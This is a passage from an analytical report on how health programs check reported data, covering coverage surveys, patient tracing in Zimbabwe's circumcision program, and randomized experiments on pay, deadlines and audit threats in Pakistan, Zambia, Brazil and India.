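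Parents can also remember doses that were never given. Roll-Hansen and colleagues summarize 16 comparisons, gathered by Lim and colleagues, of parents' answers with better evidence. Estimates from parents' memory were too low in five, too high in seven, and about right in four. This gives some reassurance about the average, but not about any particular country.

Errors in choosing households tend to make vaccination coverage look too high. A family that spends all day in the fields is likely to miss both the interviewer and the vaccination clinic. Unvaccinated children are more likely to die before a survey reaches them. Standard surveys also interview women, so they can miss orphans and children who live only with their fathers. If these biases dominate, true coverage is lower than the survey figure, and the government's exaggeration is larger than it appears.

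Survey results can also be out of date. Children who are 12 to 23 months old at the interview were due their third dose many months earlier, results take several more months to appear, and many countries run a survey only every three to five years. An official figure for this year may therefore differ from the latest survey because vaccination has actually improved. Researchers can reduce this problem by matching children to the year they were due the dose. When Lim and colleagues compared pairs of surveys that covered children born in the same period, the confidence intervals overlapped in nine of 11 cases.

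None of these errors is likely to explain the gaps of nearly 50 points in Niger and Mali. A steady bias also would not make the gap grow after 2000, because it would affect the earlier surveys equally. Memory could have become less reliable as vaccination schedules grew more complicated, which Cutts and colleagues warn about. This is a more serious objection to the before-and-after comparisons. The measles comparison only partly resolves it, because a single measles dose is easier to remember than the third dose in a series.

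### Checking reports from a desk

Because surveys are slow and expensive, programs also review reports for figures that seem implausible. Gavi (2019) requires annual desk reviews, in which reviewers check how many reports arrived, look for unusual numbers, and compare population estimates from different sources.

*Data quality of reported child immunization coverage in 194 countries* (Rau, Lüdecke and colleagues, 2022) applied checks of this kind to the figures that governments sent to WHO and UNICEF for 2000 to 2019. The checks covered four doses: the tuberculosis vaccine at birth, the first and third doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and the first measles dose.

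| Check | What counted as an anomaly | A possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A missing figure | A late report |
| Sudden jumps | A change of 10 percent or more in a year | A vaccine shortage |
| Repeated figures | Exactly the same number as the year before | A population estimate that nobody updated |
| Related vaccines | At least as many third doses as first doses | Fewer births than the year before |
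| Coverage limit | Coverage of 100 percent or more | A population estimate that is too low |
| Population | A number of infants 10 percent or more away from the UN's | An error in the UN's estimate |

They also compared the numbers of births and surviving infants that each government used. If a government listed 100,000 births and 103,000 surviving infants, its figures would imply that more babies reached their first birthday than were born.

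Anomalies appeared in 47 percent of the data points. Population figures had the highest rate, at 91 percent, compared with 26 percent for dose counts, but the researchers used different checks for the two. They then combined the figures into one report for each country, year and vaccine, and flagged any report that contained an anomaly. They could remove a flag on a government's raw figures if its own corrected estimate passed the checks. The estimated chance of a flag was 18.2 percent overall and fell by 5.1 percent a year. Countries with Gavi's support did not differ significantly from the average.

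Flags show reviewers where to ask questions. Rau and colleagues acknowledge that some flagged reports were probably fine and that some bad ones passed. Invented figures can pass easily if whoever invents them avoids sudden changes. The repeated totals from Yomju county in North Korea would fail a check for copied numbers, but Tanchon's suspiciously even monthly totals would look like excellent data to a reviewer searching for sudden changes.

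Reports can also become tidier and more exaggerated at the same time. The Center for Global Development's *Routine Vaccination Data Is Becoming Systematically Biased Toward Optimism* examines the corrections that WHO and UNICEF make when they compare governments' figures with other evidence. In 1999 the corrections for low-income countries nearly canceled out, averaging less than one percentage point. By 2017 WHO and UNICEF were lowering these countries' figures by an average of six points. They lowered more than a quarter of the figures by at least 10 points and raised only 1 percent by that much. The cause is unclear, and WHO and UNICEF may have become stricter. Gavi's payment per child can't explain the last part of the trend, because *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* (McQueston, 2014) already describes that scheme as defunct.

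A country now meets Gavi's benchmark for agreement between the two sources if its reported coverage is within 10 percentage points of its survey coverage. In 2017, the latest year given on a Gavi page updated in February 2026, 47 percent of the countries Gavi supported met the benchmark. The target for 2020 was 53 percent. The margin is generous, since 10 points in a country with a million infants amounts to 100,000 children, for whom the old scheme could have paid two million dollars. A country can also meet the benchmark because two errors cancel out, as in the district with 1,600 invented doses.

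### From a national gap to a single clinic

If a country's reported vaccination coverage differs from a survey's estimate by much more than the survey's margin of error, the reported figure is probably wrong, provided that the survey was sound and covered the same children. If the gap appears when payments begin, and grows more for the vaccine that earns the money, there is good reason to think the payments affected reporting. Neither finding shows who was responsible or whether they meant to deceive.

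Roll-Hansen and colleagues visited Uganda, Malawi, Mozambique and Zambia in 2009 and found that the health workers who recorded doses were usually unaware of Gavi's payments. The workers did know that supervisors complained when figures looked low but rarely when they looked high. Some reported extra vaccinations to cover up wasted vaccine. In Mozambique, some clinics had tallied all the children's cards before anyone saw a doctor or nurse, so the count included children who didn't need a dose that day. A ministry could have passed on all these errors without changing any figures itself.

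A national survey also includes too few children to test one clinic's report. A survey of 1,800 children in a country with 1,000 clinics averages fewer than two children per clinic, and most clinics have none because the sample comes from a limited number of areas. Measuring coverage around one clinic to within 10 percentage points would take roughly 60 to 100 children, even with a simple random sample. Some of those children would have been vaccinated elsewhere, and some of the clinic's patients would live outside the area. To test the clinic's report, an auditor has to start with the names in its register and look for those people.

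## Tracing patients to see whether the service happened

The circumcision program in Zimbabwe traced patients on a large scale. It also recounted the records of the same clinics, so the two methods can be compared. Population Services International (PSI), a health organization, ran the program with the country's health ministry. PSI received money for each circumcision, and its clinic staff earned a payment for each one on top of their basic salary.

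The Gates Foundation, which funded the program, required a check of a quarter of all reported procedures against clinic records. *Increasing the Use of Verification Results within Performance-Based Financing Programs*, Gorman's 2024 doctoral thesis, gives a total of 146,924 reported circumcisions. Verifiers reviewed 36,877 of them, at 144 of the program's 355 locations. PSI chose mostly busy locations, so the results may not hold for small ones. A record passed if it contained ten items, including the patient's name, address and phone number, his consent, and the provider's signature. Of the procedures reviewed, 34,713 had such a record, which gave the program a verification factor of 0.94 on the recount alone. Most programs would accept that.

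The verifiers then drew about a tenth of the complete records at random and tried to find the 3,676 patients named in them. They phoned when they could and otherwise went to the patient's home, giving up after three attempts. They first asked whether the patient was circumcised. If he said yes, he also had to give roughly the right date, the right district and the right method (surgery or a device called PrePex). These extra questions make it harder for a clinic to pad its records with the names of men circumcised at another time or place. For boys under 16, a guardian could answer.

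| What happened | Patients | Share of those sought |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewed, and all answers fit the record | 1,668 | 45% |
| Interviewed, and not circumcised | 151 | 4% |
| Interviewed and circumcised, but another answer did not fit | 191 | 5% |
| Known locally, but away, moved or dead | 250 | 7% |
| Unknown locally, with too little contact information | 503 | 14% |
| Unknown locally, with enough contact information | 495 | 13% |
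| Unknown locally, with an invalid address | 143 | 4% |
| Unknown locally, with no further explanation | 160 | 4% |
| Interview data lost | 87 | 2% |
| Other | 28 | 1% |

### What the missing patients could mean

The 1,668 confirmed circumcisions make up 83 percent of the 2,010 interviews, but only 45 percent of the patients sought. The true figure for the program depends on the 1,666 people for whom there is no interview. If x is the share of them who would have confirmed their record, then

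confirmed share = (1,668 + 1,666x) ÷ 3,676

If every missing patient was invented, x is 0 and the confirmed share is 45 percent. If every one was real and would have given the right answers, x is 1 and the share is 91 percent. The missing patients therefore leave a range of 45 points, which the interviews can't narrow. Sampling error is much smaller, at less than two percentage points either way. Looking for ten times as many people would reduce that error, but the range would stay as wide.

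How strictly one treats wrong answers matters much less. Of the 191 circumcised patients whose answers didn't match the records, 114 were wrong only about the date and 58 only about the method. The interviews took place one to 12 months after the recorded procedure, and nearly a quarter of the verifiers thought some patients didn't understand the difference between the two methods. If only the patients who denied being circumcised count as unconfirmed, the bounds move to 51 and 96 percent.

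Neither end of the original range is likely. The low end is probably too low because neighbors knew 250 of the missing patients, so at least those patients existed, and the 87 lost interviews aren't evidence against anyone. The missing patients probably wouldn't have confirmed their records more often than the patients the verifiers found, so a ceiling of 83 percent is more realistic than 91.

The verifiers told Gorman and colleagues that village leaders and other contacts would normally fail to recognize about 15 percent of names. They failed to recognize 35 percent, or 1,301 patients, which is about 750 more than expected. As a rough estimate, if those 750 were all invented and everyone else would have answered as the interviewed patients did, the confirmed share would be about 66 percent. But the 15 percent was a guess the verifiers made after the fieldwork, when they already knew how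 many people they had failed to find.

Even the lower bound depends on the confirmations being correct. Four verifiers said a mobilizer, one of the workers who recruited patients, had deliberately taken them to the wrong person. Four admitted they had occasionally completed an interview without being certain they had the right man. But the verifiers never looked for the patients behind the 2,164 procedures without a complete record, some of whom were presumably circumcised too.

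### Signs of invention and other explanations

Gorman and colleagues interviewed 34 of the verifiers, who had carried out about three-quarters of the patient interviews. Many of their suspicions came from the forms. Some had seen the same signature on several patients' consent forms, or details that appeared to have been copied from one form to another. Some addresses could not have been right. One was a bus stop, others were houses that everyone in the area knew had been demolished, and one was on "Harare Street" in a rural area with no such street.

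The search for patients also raised suspicions. Mobilizers who had walked from village to village recruiting men should have been able to lead verifiers back to most of them, but some could not find the people they had supposedly recruited. One verifier said that he or she had asked at the shops, and then a man who knew everyone in the village, and was told that nobody of that name lived there. The mobilizer suggested that the patient had moved. However, three verifiers had no suspicions about the staff, and one of them said the mobilizers took him straight to the patients' homes.

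Verifiers could fail to find a real patient for many reasons. The program did not require a specific address, and some forms gave only a large village or a school. Some verifiers said they could have found more people with more time and transport money. Nearly half of the verifiers said patients had admitted giving misleading contact details, such as a nickname or an uncle's name, and the verifiers had no hard evidence that anyone else had given false information.

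The 151 patients who denied being circumcised are more troubling, because the verifiers found them and each had a complete record. They commonly said they had signed up and then backed out. Staff often filled in most of a form in advance, leaving a few items for after the procedure. Someone must have completed those items for a procedure that never happened, and the verifiers disagreed about whether this was a mistake or deliberate. Either way, the program could have paid for a circumcision that was never done, and recounting the records would not have revealed the problem.

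### Whether good records predict real patients

Gorman and colleagues tested whether clinics with good records also tended to have patients who confirmed them, and found almost no linear relationship. The correlation between a location's recount result and its tracing result was −0.034, where 1 means the two rise together exactly and 0 means no linear relationship. They also classed each location as over-reporting or not on each measure, using the common 10 percent cutoff, and the two measures agreed at 58 of 136 locations, or 43 percent. These results suggest that a program can't use recounts, which are cheaper, to predict what tracing would find.

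The figure probably understates how closely the two measures are related. The verifiers interviewed an average of only about 14 patients per location, so a location's tracing result could be poor by chance. Most locations also did well on the recount, which leaves little variation to compare. Both problems pull a correlation toward zero, and the study can't rule out a modest relationship. Even so, a program deciding whom to pay could learn almost nothing from a good recount about whether patients at that location would confirm their records.

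### Higher payments for some patients

PSI and its mobilizers earned more for patients aged 15 to 29, the program's target group, so comparing age groups is a better test of whether money affected the records. Gorman and colleagues' companion study of risk factors used the first check at each location, which covered 2,565 of the patients. Verifiers had interviewed roughly 69 percent of the boys under 15 but only 46 percent of the target group.

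The study reports its results as odds ratios, adjusted for differences such as the type of clinic and its distance from the main facility. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds are twice as high in one group as in another. If 20 percent of boys under 15 failed to confirm their record, their odds of failing would be 1 to 4. An odds ratio of 2 for the older group would make its odds 2 to 4, meaning 33 percent failed to confirm. The comparison group in this table is boys under 15, and the figures in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals.

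| Age | Not interviewed | Interviewed but did not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 29 (higher payment) | 2.92 (2.38–3.59) | 2.21 (1.49–3.26) |
| 30 or more | 2.09 (1.30–3.37) | 1.15 (0.48–2.74) |

The study's abstract gives 2.92 as the figure for over-reporting, but the results tables show that this is the figure for patients whom nobody interviewed. The figure for over-reporting is 2.21.

Men of 30 and over are a useful comparison because they brought in no extra money. They were also hard to find, so much of the difficulty in finding the target group may simply be because grown men, unlike schoolboys, go away to work. But only the target group showed a clear excess of unconfirmed records, which fits with staff or mobilizers completing forms for the patients who brought in extra money. This evidence is weak because there were only about 58 interviews with men of 30 or more, and the interval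 is wide enough to include an effect as large as the target group's. Gorman and colleagues also mention stigma, which could have led some age groups to give false details more often than others.

Nobody asked the patients to confirm their age, so the tracing questions would have missed one simple way of exploiting the higher rate. A 13-year-old boy recorded as 15 would have passed if his other answers were right.

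Two other results held up when the researchers dropped the patients with incomplete data. One was that records from a district's second round of checks had lower odds of being over-reported (odds ratio 0.39). Staff may have become more careful once they knew verifiers would visit patients. But nobody assigned the rounds at random, and the program was expanding from 12 health facilities to 32 over the same period.

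Patients interviewed in person were also more likely to contradict their record than those interviewed by phone, with an odds ratio of 1.61. Gorman and colleagues suggest that verifiers could build trust and ask better questions face to face. Another possible reason is that verifiers visited people they couldn't reach by phone, and a form with a wrong number may contain other errors.

The researchers tried to correct for missing patients by giving more weight to interviewed patients with similar records. This works if the missing patients are real people who happened to be out. It can't correct for invented patients, because their records resemble those of real patients but they have no answers to estimate.

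### Tracing in Afghanistan and India

A program in Afghanistan had much better results. According to *Verification of Performance in Results-Based Financing (RBF)*, a World Bank case study by Cashin, Fleisher and Hashemi, the program mainly paid bonuses for maternal and child services, such as antenatal care, deliveries and vaccinations. Independent monitors checked the clinics' monthly reports every quarter by matching records and visiting the homes of randomly chosen patients. In *Structural, institutional and organizational factors associated with successful pay for performance programmes*, a review of such schemes, Patel (2018) reports that audits on 1,100 clinic visits confirmed over 95 percent of the records used for payment, and more than 29,000 household visits confirmed 89 percent of the services.

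If the monitors counted patients they couldn't find as unconfirmed, at most 11 percent of the sampled services never happened. In Zimbabwe, the same assumption gives a maximum of 55 percent. Patel concludes that reporting was largely genuine. A new mother is probably easier to find than a young man who works away from home, and she has less reason to hide a vaccination than a schoolboy has to hide a circumcision.

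Afghan health workers also had less reason to cheat than the size of their bonuses suggests. *Effectiveness of a pay-for-performance intervention to improve maternal and child health services* reports that the scheme was part of a trial that randomly assigned 442 clinics in 11 provinces to receive bonuses or serve as a comparison. The bonuses started at about 6 to 11 percent of a worker's base salary and later rose to between 14 and 28 percent. But only 38 percent of workers surveyed at the clinics with bonuses knew that they had received any. A worker who doesn't know that a form is worth money has little reason to invent one, so the Afghan results are weaker evidence of how clinics behave when the incentive is clear.

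Researchers in the Indian district of Palwal avoided much of the problem of memory by calling families soon after the visits they asked about. *Lessons from implementation research...* was mainly a study of infections in newborns, but the team also checked whether community health workers had made the seven home visits that the government recommends between the first and 42nd days after a birth. The team made 16,977 calls, each within 48 hours of a scheduled visit. Of 2,001 mothers they followed throughout, 336 (17 percent) said no one had come, although the workers' official records showed at least some visits to every mother.

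The contrast is weaker evidence of invented visits than it seems. *Lessons from implementation research on community management of Possible Serious Bacterial Infection* explains that the workers handed over records for only 1,475 of the 3,254 births in the study area and held back the incomplete ones, so mothers who received no visits may be missing from the records. Even so, an auditor who received only the complete records would have had no sign that any mother had gone without visits.

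### Community groups and surprise visits in Benin

Benin's program planned to have community organizations trace patients every quarter. The agency that helped run the program drew a random sample of patients, and the organizations hired interviewers to find them, ask whether they had received the service, and record how satisfied they were. According to *Exploring implementation practices in results-based financing*, a partial analysis of the first survey, from the third quarter of 2013, showed that the share of patients interviewers could not find ranged from 12 to 47 percent. Nobody analyzed the satisfaction data, and the organizations carried out the surveys less often than planned.

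The range from 12 to 47 percent might reflect invented patients or long distances. Interviewers described long journeys to reach patients, especially in the rural north. They also had little reason to keep looking, because the organizations received a fixed sum however many patients they traced and paid interviewers too little to cover their expenses. The agency was supposed to supervise the work, but the organizations' contracts didn't make them answerable to it. Many of these "community" groups were national organizations based in Cotonou, the country's largest city.

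The same interviewers were supposed to visit clinics unannounced every six months, but they never did. They were meant to observe waiting times and how staff received patients, not to check the reported numbers. But an unannounced visitor can also count the patients who come that day and later compare the count with the register. Staff can't prepare for this as the Kenyan health worker did when she wrote out new tally sheets the day before an audit. In Zimbabwe, the verifiers had come to do a recount when they found nurses filling in forms in an empty clinic, which the finished forms would not have shown.

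A surprise visit covers only the day it happens. Staff may keep an accurate register while the visitor is watching and add false names to other days later. Comparing the day of the visit with similar days would help detect this. If a clinic saw 12 patients during the visit but its register shows about 30 on every similar day, someone should ask why, although the clinic may just have had a quiet day.

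### How programs pay the people who trace patients

The way tracers are paid can affect their results, as it did in Burkina Faso's program. Gorman and colleagues report that a tracer earned money for a patient only if the patient's answers matched the clinic's record, and earned nothing if the patient was away. An honest tracer who found that a patient had been invented would have earned nothing for a day's work, while one who made up a matching interview would have been paid. The tracers falsified most of their results, in an organized way.

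Turcotte-Tremblay, Gali-Gali and colleagues (2017) studied this tracing in *Unintended consequences of community verifications for performance-based financing in Burkina Faso* and advise skepticism toward high scores. If a clinic invents patients and a tracer invents interviews with them, their records will appear to agree perfectly. Zimbabwe's program paid its verifiers by the day, so they had no reason to prefer one answer over another. They are also unlikely to have invented interviews on a large scale, since people making up answers would hardly have reported 45 percent of the patients missing.

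In Burkina Faso, Turcotte-Tremblay and colleagues also found that tracing broke patients' confidentiality and caused trouble in some marriages, and that people feared retaliation from health workers. A stranger who comes to the house asking about a clinic visit may reveal it to a husband or parent who didn't know. Tracing is therefore least suitable for the services that patients most want to keep private, and for these services it is also hardest to tell why a patient can't be found.

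### Why programs still pay on the records

Many programs collect tracing results and then don't use them. Gorman and colleagues reviewed ten studies of verification that gave numerical results. Seven included tracing, but three of those stated that nobody used the findings to hold anyone accountable. The other three studies had no tracing, so payment depended on records alone in six of the ten. Yet clinic records can be unreliable on a large scale. *An Exploration of the Unintended Consequences of Performance-Based Financing* describes registers being altered at all six of the clinics it studied in Burkina Faso.

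Cost is one reason, and Benin suspended its tracing partly because of it. Another is that tracing often happens too irregularly to fit a payment schedule. Kiendrébéogo and colleagues found that community organizations in Côte d'Ivoire traced patients only occasionally. The last three rechecks of their work were within 10 percent of the original results, so the results may have been usable when they existed. Managers may also be reluctant to punish clinics. At meetings to approve Benin's results, officials often preferred to talk to a clinic that had over-reported rather than cut its payment, even when the evidence came from an ordinary recount.

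The hardest problem is deciding who is at fault when a patient can't be found. The nurse may have invented the patient, the patient may have given a relative's name, or the verifier may have run out of money for fuel. Cutting the clinic's payment in every such case would punish honest staff for other people's actions, but ignoring them all would let dishonest staff keep the money.

Gorman and colleagues think a program should always reduce payment when a patient's answers don't plausibly match the record, even if the cause is unknown, because otherwise it pays for services that may not have happened. They advise caution about reducing payment for patients nobody can find, unless the program has a good estimate of how many are missing for reasons outside the clinic's control. They also recommend collecting better contact details and avoiding per-service payment for things patients are ashamed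 of or likely to forget.

Penalizing only contradictory interviews is fair to honest clinics, but it would have ignored almost five-sixths of the unconfirmed records in Zimbabwe, where there were 342 contradictory interviews and 1,666 missing patients. It would also encourage dishonest clinics to invent people with vague addresses instead of reusing the names of real patients, who might be found and asked. Requiring detailed contact information before paying would reduce this problem, though a clinic can invent a detailed address too.

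A program could get the missing estimate by having unannounced visitors note the names of patients they see receive a service, then mixing those names in with the ones it sends to its tracers. Suppose the tracers fail to find 30 of 100 of these patients. A clinic where they can't find 35 percent of patients would then look ordinary, but one where they can't find 60 percent would need to explain why. The visitors would have to record the details that patients gave to the clinic, including false names, because the tracers work from those details.

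## Field experiments on pay, deadlines and the threat of audit

In Zimbabwe, the patients who brought in the higher payment were also the most likely to have unconfirmed records. But they were young men, who are hard to find for other reasons, so the payment may not have been the cause. Researchers can settle this kind of question with an experiment that randomly assigns which workers earn more for a report or which clinics expect an audit. Any later difference in accuracy is then due to the pay, the threat of an audit or chance. Few researchers have run such experiments on health reports, and the most direct one is very recent.

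### A week of home visits in Pakistan

Pakistan's Lady Health Workers visit the households in their area, record pregnancies, vaccinations and children's health, and report to a supervisor. The government uses these reports to plan vaccination drives and medicine stocks, but rarely checks them independently. The policy brief *Time, incentives, and the integrity of frontline health data* (Khan and Mustafi, 2026) describes a study in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province. Workers reported their visits for a six-day week, and independent auditors went to a random sample of the homes to ask whether the visits had happened.

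The auditors could not confirm about 36 percent of the visits reported by workers on the usual terms. The unconfirmed share rose from about 10 percent on Monday to 27 percent on Wednesday, 56 percent on Friday and 65 percent on Saturday. Workers reported few visits on Monday and about 6.5 a day from Tuesday onward, with a peak in midweek. A supervisor who saw only these totals would not have noticed that more than half of the visits reported on Friday and Saturday were invented.

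Khan and Mustafi think the workers were procrastinating. They measured each worker's present bias, the tendency to give today's effort more weight than later effort. Suppose a visit takes 10 units of effort, and a worker counts any later effort at 70 percent. On Monday, a visit that day feels like 10 units and a visit on Tuesday feels like 7, so she puts it off. On Tuesday she faces the same choice again. By Friday she has more visits left than she can make, and she falsely reports the rest. False reports rose most steeply among the most present-biased workers, which fits this explanation.

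Another possible reason is that workers may visit the nearest homes first and then be unwilling to walk to the remote ones. The trial's registration, Khan's *Financial Incentives and Dishonesty* (2026), lists the audited homes' distance from the main road as an outcome. That could help to test this explanation, but the brief gives no results for it. Forgetting by families is a less likely explanation, because they should remember Saturday's visit at least as well as Monday's.

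As in Zimbabwe, the result also depends on how the auditors treated homes they couldn't find. The registration leaves these homes out of the main measure of false reports and counts them only in a broader, secondary one. The brief says only that the audit could not confirm the visits. If it uses the main measure, the 36 percent covers only homes that the auditors found, and is much stronger evidence of false reporting than a list of missing patients.

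### Paying for each reported visit

The second part of the study tested whether pay could change this pattern. The researchers included only the 175 workers they had classed as present-biased and randomly assigned them to three groups.

The first group received a flat bonus of 500 rupees for handing in a report, whatever it contained. The other two groups received 200 rupees plus a payment for each visit they reported, up to 36 visits. Under uniform pay, every visit earned 8.3 rupees, or about three US cents. Under front-loaded pay, a visit earned 12.5 rupees in the first three days and 4.2 in the last three. A worker who reported six visits a day would have earned about 500 rupees in any group.

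Workers earned the payment for reporting a visit, and nobody had to confirm it first, so an invented visit paid as much as a real one. Even so, the share of false reports late in the week fell. The size of the drop is unclear because the brief's summary and main text give different figures.

| Result | Summary | Main text |
|---|---|---|
| False reports over the whole week, usual terms | 36% | 35% |
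| False reports on Saturday, usual terms | 66% | 65% |
| Late-week false reports, flat bonus | 56% | 56% |
| Late-week false reports, uniform pay | 42% | 45% |
| Late-week false reports, front-loaded pay | not given | 41% |
| Rise in reported visits, front-loaded pay | 8% | 9.8% |

The correct figure for uniform pay is probably 42 percent. A caption in the brief repeats it, and the main text describes the drop as roughly a quarter, which fits a fall from 56 to 42 percent better than one from 56 to 45. The main text also says that false reports fell less sharply under front-loaded pay, but gives that group the lower figure, 41 percent. An accidental swap of the two groups' figures in the text would explain this. The full paper, still in progress, should resolve the discrepancy.

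Uniform pay also did better on the estimated numbers of visits. Workers with the flat bonus made about 26 true reports in the week. Compared with them, workers on uniform pay made about four more true reports and one or two fewer false ones, while workers on front-loaded pay made about two more true reports.

If front-loaded pay raises the number of reported visits and the share of false reports stays the same, the number of false reports rises too. Khan and Mustafi say that front-loaded pay raised visits without increasing fabrication, but they base this on the share, which didn't go up. A worker with 26 true reports and a false share of 35 percent files about 40 reports, of which 14 are false. If the total rises by 9.8 percent and the share stays the same, about 15 are false. Most of the extra visits would be real.

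The limit of 36 visits may partly explain why paying for unchecked reports did not increase false reporting. If the average worker was already reporting about 40 visits, she would reach the limit without inventing any more, and another false visit would earn her nothing. The payments were also tiny. But neither point explains why false reports became less common. Khan and Mustafi suggest that uniform pay made honest reporting more attractive near the deadline, but workers would have earned the same for a false report, so it isn't clear how this would work. Perhaps being paid for visits made some workers feel they ought to make them.

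The result is provisional. The 175 workers were split into three groups of about 58, and the registration allows for at most six audited reports per worker. If half of those reports fell late in the week, each group had about 175 late-week reports. With samples of that size, the margin of error for the difference between two groups is about 10 percentage points either way, and more if the same workers tend to make several false reports. The brief describes the drop under uniform pay as statistically significant but gives no confidence intervals.

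Khan also registered the trial in July 2026, a month after the brief appeared, so the registration can't show that the researchers chose their outcomes before they saw any results. It describes the trial as continuing until the end of December 2026, with up to 450 workers, so the estimates may change. The trial covered only one week of reporting. Over several months, workers might discover that they can collect the payment without leaving home.

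In an earlier experiment, *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance*, Khan (2023) randomly assigned Pakistani health workers in 710 communities to receive performance pay, training that stressed the purpose of their job, or both. Performance pay had another limit here, as it improved only home visits, the task it rewarded. The training improved unpaid tasks as well as home visits, but adding it to the pay led to fewer home visits than pay alone.

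### Telling clinics their chance of an audit

The Pakistani researchers used audits only to measure honesty. Zambia tested whether the threat of an audit could change it, in a pay-for-performance pilot that ran from 2012 to 2014. The pilot paid rural health centers for nine maternal and child services, and workers' bonuses averaged about 10 percent of their government salaries.

In the pilot, a lottery set each clinic's audit probability at 10, 30 or 100 percent. Grover and colleagues report that clinics knew their own probability, but that external auditors eventually visited all of the paid clinics. This is a good design because it gave the researchers accuracy data on clinics that had thought an audit unlikely as well as on those that had expected one. If auditors had visited only the clinics drawn for audit, they would have made few visits in the 10 percent group, and the researchers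 would have had little to compare.

But the answer is hard to find in print. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Impact evaluation of Zambia Health Results-Based Financing Pilot* (2014), lists the effect of audit likelihood on accuracy as one of three main research questions. Its planned outcomes include whether clinics kept their records up to date, but not whether their reports were accurate. It links to a single results article, from 2018. Grover and colleagues had the data, but they used the audit groups only as an input for predicting which clinics would over-report and give no separate result for each group. If an estimate exists, it is most likely in the full evaluation, the World Bank's *Impact evaluation of Zambia's health results-based financing pilot project* (2016).

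Grover and colleagues do show how common over-reporting was among 140 clinics for which they had recounts for every month of 2013. Between 15 and 23 percent of the clinics over-reported in each quarter, by the 10 percent cutoff used for the bonus. During the year, 81 clinics never over-reported, and six did so in every quarter. These figures don't show whether pay made reports less accurate, because the published totals combine the 105 paid clinics with 35 outside the pilot.

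Even a large gap between the stated probabilities might not have changed clinics' reporting much. District committees compared every paid clinic's reports with its paper records throughout the pilot, so a clinic in the 10 percent group could still expect someone to check its figures. The external audit took place only once, after two years, so a nurse filling in a monthly report in early 2013 may not have thought much about it.

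### A higher audit risk in Brazil

Results were published from a larger experiment in Brazil, although it concerned local government spending rather than clinic reports. Since 2003, the federal audit agency has selected municipalities by televised lottery, and its auditors spend about two weeks in each examining how it used federal money. For *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, Litschig and Zamboni (2011) worked with the agency to raise the risk of an audit for some municipalities.

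In May 2009, the agency drew 120 municipalities and wrote to their mayors that auditors would visit 30 of the municipalities a year later. These mayors faced a 25 percent chance of an audit, compared with about 5 percent in the remaining 5,400 municipalities. In May 2010, the auditors examined 30 municipalities from each group. Litschig and Zamboni also included 60 ordinary municipalities that the agency had audited two months earlier, to make the comparison more precise.

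The audits covered purchasing, primary health care and cash payments to poor families. The last column of the table gives the change in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| What the auditors found | At the usual risk | Effect of the higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases with evidence of corruption | 32% | −15 (−25 to −5) |
| Audited money involved in corrupt purchases | 18% | −10 (−17 to −4) |
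| Families who said health workers visited less than once a month | 50% | about 0 (−21 to 21) |
| Families whose cash payment didn't fit their income | 14% | about 0 (−6 to 7) |

The higher risk of audit cut corruption in purchasing by nearly half. Almost all of the drop came from purchases in which officials could restrict who bid, where evidence of corruption fell from 37 percent to about 18 percent. Open auctions had less corruption to begin with, and the higher audit risk had no clear effect on them.

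The second row of the table is less reliable than the first. Auditors rarely recorded how much money an irregularity involved, so Litschig and Zamboni counted the whole amount under inspection whenever the auditors found corruption. Without that step, the difference between the groups is similar in relative terms but no longer statistically significant.

Of the areas audited, health care is the closest to the subject of clinic reports, and the auditors found many problems there besides the missing home visits. Sixty-three percent of families said the local health post was not usually open when it should have been, and 22 percent said a doctor had not seen them when they needed one. None of the eight health care measures improved when the risk of audit was higher.

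Litschig and Zamboni offer two explanations. First, Brazilian officials must document every step of a purchase, so an auditor can collect papers that would stand up in court. But if a family says the health post was closed and the staff say it was open, the auditor has no way to tell who is right. Second, an official who rigs a purchase can go to prison, while a health worker who doesn't turn up can at worst lose their job.

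The threat of an audit didn't change cash payments either, but for a different reason. Most families were already following the rules, perhaps because neighbors and local managers could easily see how many children a family had and roughly what it earned. Those neighbors and managers would have learned little from an audit.

The health result is too uncertain to prove that the threat did nothing. Its interval includes a drop of 21 points in missing home visits, which would be a big improvement. The experiment also can't separate the effect of better evidence from that of harsher punishment. It raised only the risk of an audit, by the same amount for purchasing as for health care, and the two areas differed in both evidence and punishment, along with much else.

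The officials may also have only tidied up their paperwork, since they had a year's warning and the auditors who measured the corruption relied partly on documents the officials had supplied. Litschig and Zamboni describe an Indonesian trial by Benjamin Olken that helps to address this concern. The trial raised the audit probability for road projects from 4 to 100 percent, and missing spending fell by 8 percentage points according to independent engineers who inspected the roads. Litschig and Zamboni say they still can't rule out that the Brazilian officials moved corruption to money that the federal agency doesn't audit, or put it off until the audit risk returned to normal.

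Dizon-Ross, Dupas and Robinson (2017) studied programs that gave out subsidized bednets through clinics in Ghana, Kenya and Uganda. About 80 percent of eligible people received the subsidy, and up to 15 percent of subsidies went to people who weren't eligible. In Ghana, the researchers told some clinics that they would be audited and could lose the program if the audit found irregularities. The threat had no measurable effect. Staff were already following the rules fairly well, and Litschig and Zamboni add that the auditors came from a nongovernmental organization with no record of catching anyone.

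In India, another nongovernmental organization recorded whether nurses were present at randomly chosen clinics. Absences fell at first, but eighteen months after the scheme began, it had no effect because the officials who ran it had undermined it. The organization was still recording attendance, but the nurses had less and less reason to worry about the results.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

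All of these threats work only if auditors report what they find. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the main problem was getting them to do so. Industrial plants had to submit regular pollution audits by private firms, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the customer.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement with 473 plants over two years. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements soon afterward, without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more when their readings were accurate.

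Under the ordinary system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, but repeat measurements showed that emissions were often above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer expect a favorable report.

The new rules took effect together, so the trial can't separate the effects of the lottery, the central fund and the repeat measurements. It does show that members of the same profession can report very differently when their income no longer depends on the customer's approval. Burkina Faso's program, by contrast, paid its tracers only for matching answers. A health program could copy much of the Gujarat scheme by assigning verifiers at random, paying them regardless of what they find, and sending someone else to repeat a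 few of their visits.

### When pay makes reports worse

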